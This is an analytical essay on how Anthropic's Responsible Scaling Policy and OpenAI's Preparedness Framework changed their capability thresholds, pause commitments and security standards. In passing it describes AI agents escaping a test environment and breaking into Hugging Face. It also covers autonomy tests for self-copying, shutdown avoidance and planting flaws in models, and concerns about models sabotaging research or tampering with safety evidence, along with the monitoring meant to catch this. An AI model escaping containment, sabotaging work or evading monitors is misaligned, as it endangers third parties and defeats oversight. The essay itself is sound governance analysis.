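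The reaction to version 3.0 in February 2026 was much stronger, because Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The blogger Zvi collected many of the responses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people must be able to rely on commitments "when the environment is not favourable, not just when they're easy to make". He accused Anthropic and its staff of using the old policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. A commenter named aysja wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise.

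Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made plans based on those promises. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, including his own, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

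Version 3.0 was the second time Anthropic had disappointed some critics. Ruben Bloom recalled that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did push the frontier, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it, and now, he said, "that too has caved". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said that AI companies always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that months later, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin still listed the abandoned commitment among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including strict biology filters and the delay of a model called Mythos.

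These quotations show that Anthropic lost credibility with people who follow it closely, though Yudkowsky says he never believed in the policy. They don't show how governments or customers reacted. The effect on rivals could matter more. Williams and Freund note that many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that some will now weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports and roadmap that Anthropic offered in exchange.

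Frequent revisions also make planning harder, even when each one is defensible. Anthropic issued four more versions in the five months after version 3.0. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. A rival or official who had based a rule on the February wording would already have had to check it again.

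### Whether a revisable commitment is a commitment

Much of the dispute was about the word "commitment". Before the change, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy specified when the company would pause. He called the conditions "very clear" and pointed to a bolded passage. After the change, he said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company hasn't committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

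Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions and always contained an escape clause, so the commitment to pause was never unconditional. According to Williams and Freund, the original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in effect from October 2024, widened the clause to cover less careful competitors in general, which made the commitment depend on how rivals behaved.

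Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and never mentioned that this depended on other companies adopting a similar policy. Zvi adds that the old clause applied only if another developer had passed a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to pass a threshold.

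The earlier example with invented costs may help settle part of this dispute. A developer that can revise a commitment still has reason to keep it when keeping it costs less than revising it. If revising costs 3, a promise that costs 2 to keep is a real commitment, but one that costs 10 is not. This fits Anthropic's behavior, since it built expensive filters to comply with its old policy but removed the duty to pause before that duty applied. It also fits the proposals of Williams and Freund, who think Anthropic could have promised unconditionally to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

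A promise that is easier to rewrite than to keep can do harm, because the public may count on a pause that will never come. For that reason, Williams and Freund would rather the company honestly back away from a commitment than keep one it would not follow. Habryka partly agrees. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Zvi likewise thinks announcing the change early showed more integrity than slipping it in just before a release would have.

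I don't think these positions conflict. An empty promise misleads people from the time a company makes it until the company withdraws it. If companies could withdraw such promises without consequences, they would have an incentive to make more of them.

### Errors in each direction

The other main argument for holding the line doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Like the earlier case for low thresholds, it weighs a delay against a catastrophe that nobody can undo, but it applies to the decision to raise an existing line. Let *w* be the chance that a proposed higher threshold is too high, *H* the average harm if it is, and *D* the cost of the delay if the developer keeps the old threshold. On average, the developer does better by holding the line when

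*w* × *H* > *D*

In an invented example, delaying a revision does 1 unit of harm, raising the threshold in error does 1,000 units, and the chance of error is 1%. Raising the threshold then does 10 units of expected harm, compared with 1 unit for keeping it fixed, so the developer should keep it fixed even though the revision is 99% likely to be right.

The condition fails when the harm is smaller or easier to reverse. With a harm of 50, raising the threshold would lead to an average loss of only 0.5. For instance, a developer can withdraw a model offered through its own service, but it can't recall weights that people could download. It may therefore have good reason to keep a stricter rule for open release than for a closed service.

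A delay can also do more harm than it seems to. Amodei went into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If a model would save many lives, *D* includes the deaths that occur while people wait for it.

Rivals create the hardest case. Suppose that holding the line lets a less careful company take the lead, and that this raises the chance of the same catastrophe by *r*. The developer should then hold only when

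*w* × *H* > *D* + *r* × *H*

If *r* is also 1%, the expected loss is 11 from keeping the threshold fixed and 10 from raising it, so raising it becomes the better choice. Anthropic's reasoning is similar. Williams and Freund report its view that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument from rivals is fairly weak against a short delay but much stronger against a long one. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A developer might keep its lead through a six-week delay, but would almost certainly lose it in the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

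But nobody can measure *r*, and a developer that wants to proceed has a reason to choose a high estimate. Zvi expects companies to use their rivals' behaviour as "a basically universal excuse" to go forward. If five developers all reason this way, all five raise their thresholds, and each then has more reason to think poorly of the others. A rule that bound all five would remove most of *r*, which is one reason people on both sides of this debate want regulation.

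The asymmetry is also an argument only against raising a threshold, so it doesn't rule out lowering one. A threshold for biology, for example, could become too high once novices get better at using models. It would then fail to protect people even if the developer kept to it, and leaving it unchanged would be the irreversible error.

### Fixing the risk and letting the tests change

Some of these arguments apply only to certain parts of a threshold. A developer could fix the risk it accepts and change its capability descriptions, tests and cut scores whenever new evidence shows that they no longer match that risk. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules allows such changes, since they note that a policy can specify in advance how decisions will depend on later observations.

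In the invented example from the first section, ten attempted attacks a year led to an elevenfold capability threshold. If police records showed twenty attempts a year, the developer would have to tighten the threshold to sixfold to keep the same accepted risk. If they showed five, the developer could relax it to twenty-one-fold, and in either case outsiders could repeat the calculation.

This arrangement answers several complaints about fixed thresholds. The developer can replace an outdated test without breaking its promise, and critics can hold it to something definite. The arrangement would also distinguish between two kinds of change that Anthropic has made. The new tasks Anthropic used in 2024 to test whether models could work autonomously would be acceptable if they were as demanding as the old ones. Dropping the commitment to pause would require an open decision about how much more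 risk to accept. Anthropic announced that change openly, but it has never quantified the risk it accepts, so nobody can say how much more it may now be accepting.

The weakness is that the developer can still loosen the limit by changing its estimates. A company that wants to release a model can keep the accepted risk fixed but lower its estimate from ten attempts a year to five, which nearly doubles the permitted capability. The arrangement therefore works only if someone with no stake in the release checks the estimates, or if the developer has to set them before it knows how the model scored.

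It also doesn't reduce what a developer loses by pausing. If no available safeguard brings the risk under the fixed limit, the developer in the earlier example still has to choose between losing 10 by pausing and losing 3 by rewriting, and this time it is tempted to rewrite the sentence that states the accepted risk.

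## How Anthropic has redefined its thresholds

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. This section follows three parts of the policy through those versions: the threshold for automated AI research, the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the protection of models against theft.

The first version introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level is a set of safeguards. All the company's models were at ASL-2 until May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. It never fully defined ASL-4, the level meant for even more capable models.

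Each change could be a recalibration, threshold drift or an open decision to accept more risk. These are hard to tell apart because Anthropic has never put a number on the risk it accepts, and its definition of catastrophic harm has also changed. In version 1.0, published in 2023, a catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have been a catastrophe under the first definition, but may not be one now. The changelog does not mention the new definition.

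In the table, "later" means a model has to be more capable to cross the threshold than under the previous version. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Version and date | Part of the policy | Wording in brief | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Autonomy | Passes half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Starting point |
| | Misuse | Substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Starting point |
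| | Theft | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; costly for states | Starting point |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Automated research | Replaces an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speeds up progress | Later than the autonomy threshold |
| | Weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use CBRN weapons | Narrower; cyberattacks move to a watch list |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Automated research | The same two abilities, as separate levels 4 and 5 | Same abilities; lower security expected at level 4 |
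| | Weapons | Adds CBRN-4, substantial help to state programmes | New threshold above the existing one |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Theft | ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to the weights | Weaker safeguard |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Automated research | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Later than level 4, similar to level 5 |
| | Weapons | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | Narrower; radiological and nuclear weapons gone |
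| | Theft | State-level protection recommended to the industry | Weaker commitment |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Automated research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace expected without AI's help | Depends on the pace expected |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | More outside oversight of Risk Reports | No change |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Novel weapons | Replaces a scarce specialist | Later on ability, sooner on severity |
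| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Automated research | Also doubles the fastest earlier pace | Later or the same |

### From self-copying models to automated research

The first autonomy threshold concerned models that might copy themselves, gather money and computing power, and avoid shutdown. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple computer worm, planting a hidden flaw in another language model, and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, each with a computing budget of about $1,000. It reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. No later version describes a threshold test in this much detail.

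In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would no longer automatically require ASL-3, but the company would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that these abilities did not require ASL-3. The 2023 text gives this some support, since Anthropic already thought then that a model at the threshold was unlikely to survive for long in the real world. All its models were still at ASL-2, so the change did not remove a requirement already in force. Of Anthropic's revisions, this one can perhaps best be described as a recalibration. But the changelog cites no study, so outsiders have to trust the company's new view of the threat.

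Anthropic replaced the old threshold with one for automated research. A model would cross it by being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI progress. Either is much harder than doing a few hours of software work, so a model would cross this threshold later than the old one.

Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof, so that doubt counted against the model. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. Instead, it promised to show that each model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The rule became vaguer, as critics complained at the time. Anthropic followed it in May 2025 when it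 activated ASL-3 over biological weapons.

Version 2.1 split the research threshold into two levels: AI R&D-4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The abilities stayed the same, but the required safeguards changed. In version 2.0, Anthropic had required at least ASL-3 security for both and expected to need more. In version 2.1, it required ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4, plus a written case that the model would not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own, and no longer said it expected to need more security at that level. Anthropic described the split as a clarification and didn't explain the lower expectation, so the published documents don't show whether the change was a recalibration.

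The definition of level 5 used effective compute, a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which the company rounded to about 1,000. A model would reach level 5 when effective compute had grown, or seemed set to grow, about 1,000-fold in a year. The last factor was an informal estimate, and if it had been 2, the yearly total would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold.

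### One research threshold, three wordings

In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped level 4 and kept a single threshold close to level 5. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines that the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job but not double the pace of progress would have crossed level 4 but does not cross the new threshold.

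Anthropic changed the wording only two weeks after saying that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the level 4 threshold but that ruling this out was getting harder. The old rule required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not rule that out. Under the new wording, the threshold applies when Anthropic determines that a model has met it, so unclear evidence no longer has the same effect.

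The loss of protection was probably small, though. ASL-3 security had been in place since the previous May. The other duty at level 4 was the written case about a model's own goals, and Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models that have wide access to sensitive systems and might be able to sabotage them. The company therefore kept most of the safeguards but lost a warning threshold that its models were close to reaching, and outsiders cannot tell whether the risk it accepts rose as a result. The changelog gives no reason for dropping level 4 and refers readers to the announcement, where Anthropic complained in general terms that its capability levels had proved ambiguous. That is a weak reason to remove the threshold, because Anthropic could have defined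 an entry-level researcher better instead.

Readers soon found the new sentence ambiguous too. Doubling progress could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that each researcher gets twice as much done, which doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy. Version 3.0 had compared the pace of progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 compared it with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Under version 3.1, Anthropic's models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

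Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but changing the comparison could matter a great deal. In the company's example of doubling, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, so double the pace is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, far below the 1,000-fold of level 5. The 9 was only an illustration, but the threshold depends heavily on the company's own estimate of the normal pace.

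Version 3.4 raised the requirement again by adding the comparison with the fastest earlier pace, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

The same company can cross the threshold under one of the three wordings but not another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progressed by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, that the fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 12, and that the pace without AI's help would now be 8. Leaving the other conditions aside, the threshold is 20 points a year in version 3.0, 16 in version 3.1 and 24 in version 3.4. A company that progressed by 18 points in a year would have crossed it only under version 3.1. If the pace without AI's help were instead 14, the threshold would still be 20 in version 3.0 but 28 in both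 later versions. The threshold in version 3.4 is therefore never lower than in version 3.1, but either can be higher or lower than in version 3.0.

Anthropic explains the July change with a case like the first one, in which other sources of progress stop and AI only makes up for the loss. The overall pace then stays level, so there is little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The change makes sense given the threshold's stated purpose, which is to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic admits that this has been hard to define.

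But the same threshold triggers protections against other dangers, such as employees misusing powerful internal models or models tampering with the evidence about their own safety. Those dangers grow as AI does more of the research, even if overall progress doesn't speed up, and the staff-replacement test covers only the extreme case. Version 3.4 therefore recalibrates the rule if the accepted risk concerns only runaway progress, but loosens it if the accepted risk includes these other dangers.

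Anthropic's models were close to the threshold when the company changed it in July. METR's reviewers later thought that its mid-July models might already have passed the early warning threshold for automated research. Making a threshold harder to reach when models are close to it deserves suspicion, but Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold under the stricter wording. The change may have delayed that announcement by up to four months, or not at all.

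### Chemical and biological weapons

In 2023 the misuse threshold covered any model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, including by cyberattack, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offered. Version 2.0 of the policy narrowed the threshold to CBRN weapons and put cyberattacks on a list of abilities to study, because the same abilities might also help defenders. The current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

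The CBRN threshold already depended on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, which is the test the current policy applies to known weapons. In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic explained how to judge that help. It imagined attackers who had money and up to a year but no expertise, and compared what they could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure exactly where to set the threshold, and kept a confidential list of the abilities that worried it.

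Version 2.1 had added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The older threshold covered only help to amateurs. CBRN-4 would apply, for example, to a model that could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state team.

Version 3.0 replaced both with thresholds for known and novel weapons and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. The known-weapons threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped a novice build a small radioactive bomb would have crossed the old threshold as worded, but would cross none now. Anthropic didn't explain the removal in the changelog. It might have had a good reason, since the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is arguably material rather than knowledge, and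 in 2023 the company already expected some of the four fields to become less relevant. If Anthropic has evidence that language models add little to these risks, the removal was a recalibration. But the policy includes no such evidence, so the change can't be classified from the published record.

For chemical and biological weapons, the new wording made little difference to the models of the time. Anthropic was already treating the threshold as crossed, and in version 3.0 it promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

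The novel-weapons threshold has changed more. In version 3.0, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help a capable team make weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". CBRN-4 had set no such minimum, so a model that only sped up a state's work on an existing germ could cross CBRN-4 but not the new threshold. However, the new threshold also covered teams that did not work for a state, which CBRN-4 did not.

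In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses it if the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that most teams would need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model's help, this team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists in the world it would otherwise need. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

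Version 3.3 is therefore stricter in one respect and looser in another. A model that makes such a team much faster at developing a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but doesn't replace the specialist, crosses the February threshold but not the May one. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 crosses only the May threshold. The new wording is easier to test, because evaluators can ask specialists what they contribute and check whether the model can supply it. But as models improve, they can give "significant help" before they can fully replace a specialist, so for the worst weapons a model will probably cross the threshold later than it would have before. The changelog has one sentence on the change and no test results under either wording, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic is describing the same danger better or accepting more risk.

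Anthropic more clearly weakened the safeguards at this threshold. It had expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protection against both misuse and theft. For novel weapons, it now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics, and to advise governments on how to detect and respond to the most likely threats.

### Protection against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without filters, so every version of the policy has dealt with security. In 2023 Anthropic promised that under ASL-3, criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. By version 2.2, the standard no longer covered state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This change appears to date from October 2024, when, according to the changelog, Anthropic clarified which attackers ASL-3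 was meant to stop. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make such states much more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for a standard aimed at amateurs with biological weapons, but a state could also pass a stolen model on to others.

In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 must protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Among insiders, the standard therefore mainly covers employees without such access.

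Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and they were more likely to get one by defeating the filters than by stealing it. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees hardly affected this risk. The second was that the danger from automated research came mostly from models that might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

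The argument from small numbers is weak, because a single thief could leak the weights. If 100 employees had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year (both numbers are invented), the chance of a leak would be almost 10% a year. The leaked model could reach as many people as a model whose filters had been defeated. Theft also matters more as filters improve, and ASL-3 was supposed to bring much better filters.

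The change took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. A company that had found the wider standard too hard to meet in time would have had a reason to make the same change, though that doesn't prove this was Anthropic's motive. Anthropic published the change and its reasoning, presenting the revision as a better match between safeguard and threat, which would make it a recalibration. But it gave no estimate of the risk from insiders before or after the change, so the published record doesn't show which explanation is right.

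Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4, the next standard, aimed to make theft prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. The company expected this to take years of planning. Version 2.1 made protection against state-level attackers a minimum requirement at research level 5. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved this protection to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which called for security roughly equal to SL4 in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. The company itself promised "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. It had started these projects by April 2026, but a promise to explore better security is much weaker than a requirement to have it.

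Anthropic justified the move by the danger of losing the lead to less careful rivals. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The move was an open decision to accept more risk, though how much more is unknown. It was not a recalibration, because it rested on a forecast about competitors rather than evidence that theft had become less dangerous. Nor was it drift, because Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to keep its own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others did.

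### The end of the pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.2 of its policy was still strict. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company didn't have it, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If temporary measures also failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights.

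Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In version 3.1, it added that it remains free to pause at any other time. This reassured readers who feared the policy might prevent a pause, but the addition doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

Two kinds of document partly replaced the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious but achievable, and says it will grade itself on them but that they are not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals by launching the security research projects and writing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data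 could improve its safeguards. Both are steps towards safety, but the company could complete them without yet making any model safer. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

Risk Reports must cover safeguards as well as test results, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's policy log describes the reports as quantifying risk, although the policy doesn't list a numerical estimate among their required contents. The company must either keep to the safeguards it has described in a report or disclose noteworthy changes, and it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This is the rule most relevant to drift, because a reader who compares successive reports could notice a safeguard weakening even if the policy stayed the same.

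Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy changes, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

The policy defines "highly capable" by the automated-research threshold. Each time Anthropic makes that threshold harder to reach, it also postpones the point at which outside review becomes compulsory and its remaining promises to delay apply. The changelog does not mention this side effect.

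Williams and Freund value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, despite the reliance on self-reporting, and hope that other developers will adopt both. They leave open whether version 3.0 will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. In carrying it out, Anthropic has met some early goals and disclosed its changes, but it has also revised the wording of its most important threshold twice in five months.

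### Where the thresholds stand

Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons. Because of its November announcement, its plans for the research threshold now also apply.

That announcement would have had very different consequences under version 2.2. The old level 5 also required a doubling of the pace of progress, though from a different starting point. If Anthropic had reached it, it could not have trained or deployed such a model without protection against theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its own attempts to defeat its filters.

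The finding should also make compulsory outside review more likely, since it concerns the threshold that defines a highly capable model. But the policy applies that term to individual models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on the overall pace of progress and on models it expects to build. The company could argue that none of its current models is highly capable, so even a heavily redacted report on them needs no outside reviewer.

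## How OpenAI's cyber threshold was rewritten and then reached

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In September 2026, the company announced in a single post that its model Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, and that it would soon release the model. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards.

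### Two versions of the framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, with separate grades for the model with and without safeguards. It called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. The table compares that version with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw in an attack.

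| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| High for cyber | Unaided, shows that valuable exploits of hardened targets would work, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
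| Critical for cyber | Unaided, develops zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The same, but "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| What OpenAI grades | The model without and with safeguards | The model without safeguards; a separate report covers the safeguards |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
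| Condition for developing a Critical model | High or lower with safeguards | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must also work during development |

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, but under the 2023 rules it could not release a model graded above medium. For cybersecurity, medium meant roughly that the model more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers at important tasks. Outsiders could at least ask whether a released model exceeded that description. The new condition, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has no comparable description. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model meets it, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

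The blogger Zvi had found the lower levels useful for another reason, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they helped him think about models on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 4 (critical), with values in between.

OpenAI had a better reason for no longer grading the model with its safeguards on. It called the old method, which repeated the capability tests on the protected model, a "flawed approach". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but only 3 after OpenAI trains it to refuse. The lower score doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attacker who finds one reliable way around the refusals regains the other 57. The tests also can't detect safeguards outside the model, such as banning accounts or admitting only trusted customers. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI examines how hard each safeguard is to defeat. This is a better way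 to judge safeguards, but OpenAI no longer gives the remaining risk a grade that outsiders could compare across models.

The removal of persuasion is harder to justify. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 version had a similar definition, and it described a model with critical persuasive ability as a powerful weapon for controlling states. OpenAI cited no evidence that models had turned out to be less persuasive. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

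Zvi objected that the company had downgraded or excluded key risks, and warned readers that OpenAI's official list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI has since covered persuasion again, as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. However, the framework has no levels for this risk.

The list of changes also omits the new wording for cybersecurity. Read literally, the first test for Critical in 2023 excluded any model that failed on a single software project, so almost no model could have met it. Zvi had already complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds seemed too high. Changing "all" to "many" made the test easier to meet, which made the rule stricter. High probably became easier to reach too, because its targets now only had to be "reasonably" hardened. A stricter rule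 deserves less suspicion than a looser one. The change to "many" mattered in practice because OpenAI could hardly have shown that Astra can break into every piece of software.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that an update to the company's coding model would be the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes the classification as a precaution.

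The boundary between High and Critical was already blurred. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that a High model could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. A Critical model differs mainly in how widely it succeeds and in needing no human help. Evaluators have to judge both, so one impressive exploit can't show that a model is Critical.

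On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It published no scores. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

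OpenAI was also dealing with the effects of an accident in July, when some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework may have contributed to this gap. At High, it required protection against a model's own unauthorised actions only for "large-scale internal deployment", and the break-in happened during an evaluation.

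OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described new safeguards for training and testing. Monitoring programs would check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model processes or produces at each step. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The company also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and the press reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI based this decision on the accident and on the still preliminary evidence about Astra.

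By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and discovered two new flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra took control of a computer through a file opened in a hardened browser. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

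These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in difficult targets, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's announcement described only browser software and one operating system. The company had to extrapolate from these few targets, and it did so cautiously, giving Astra the label with the strictest duties.

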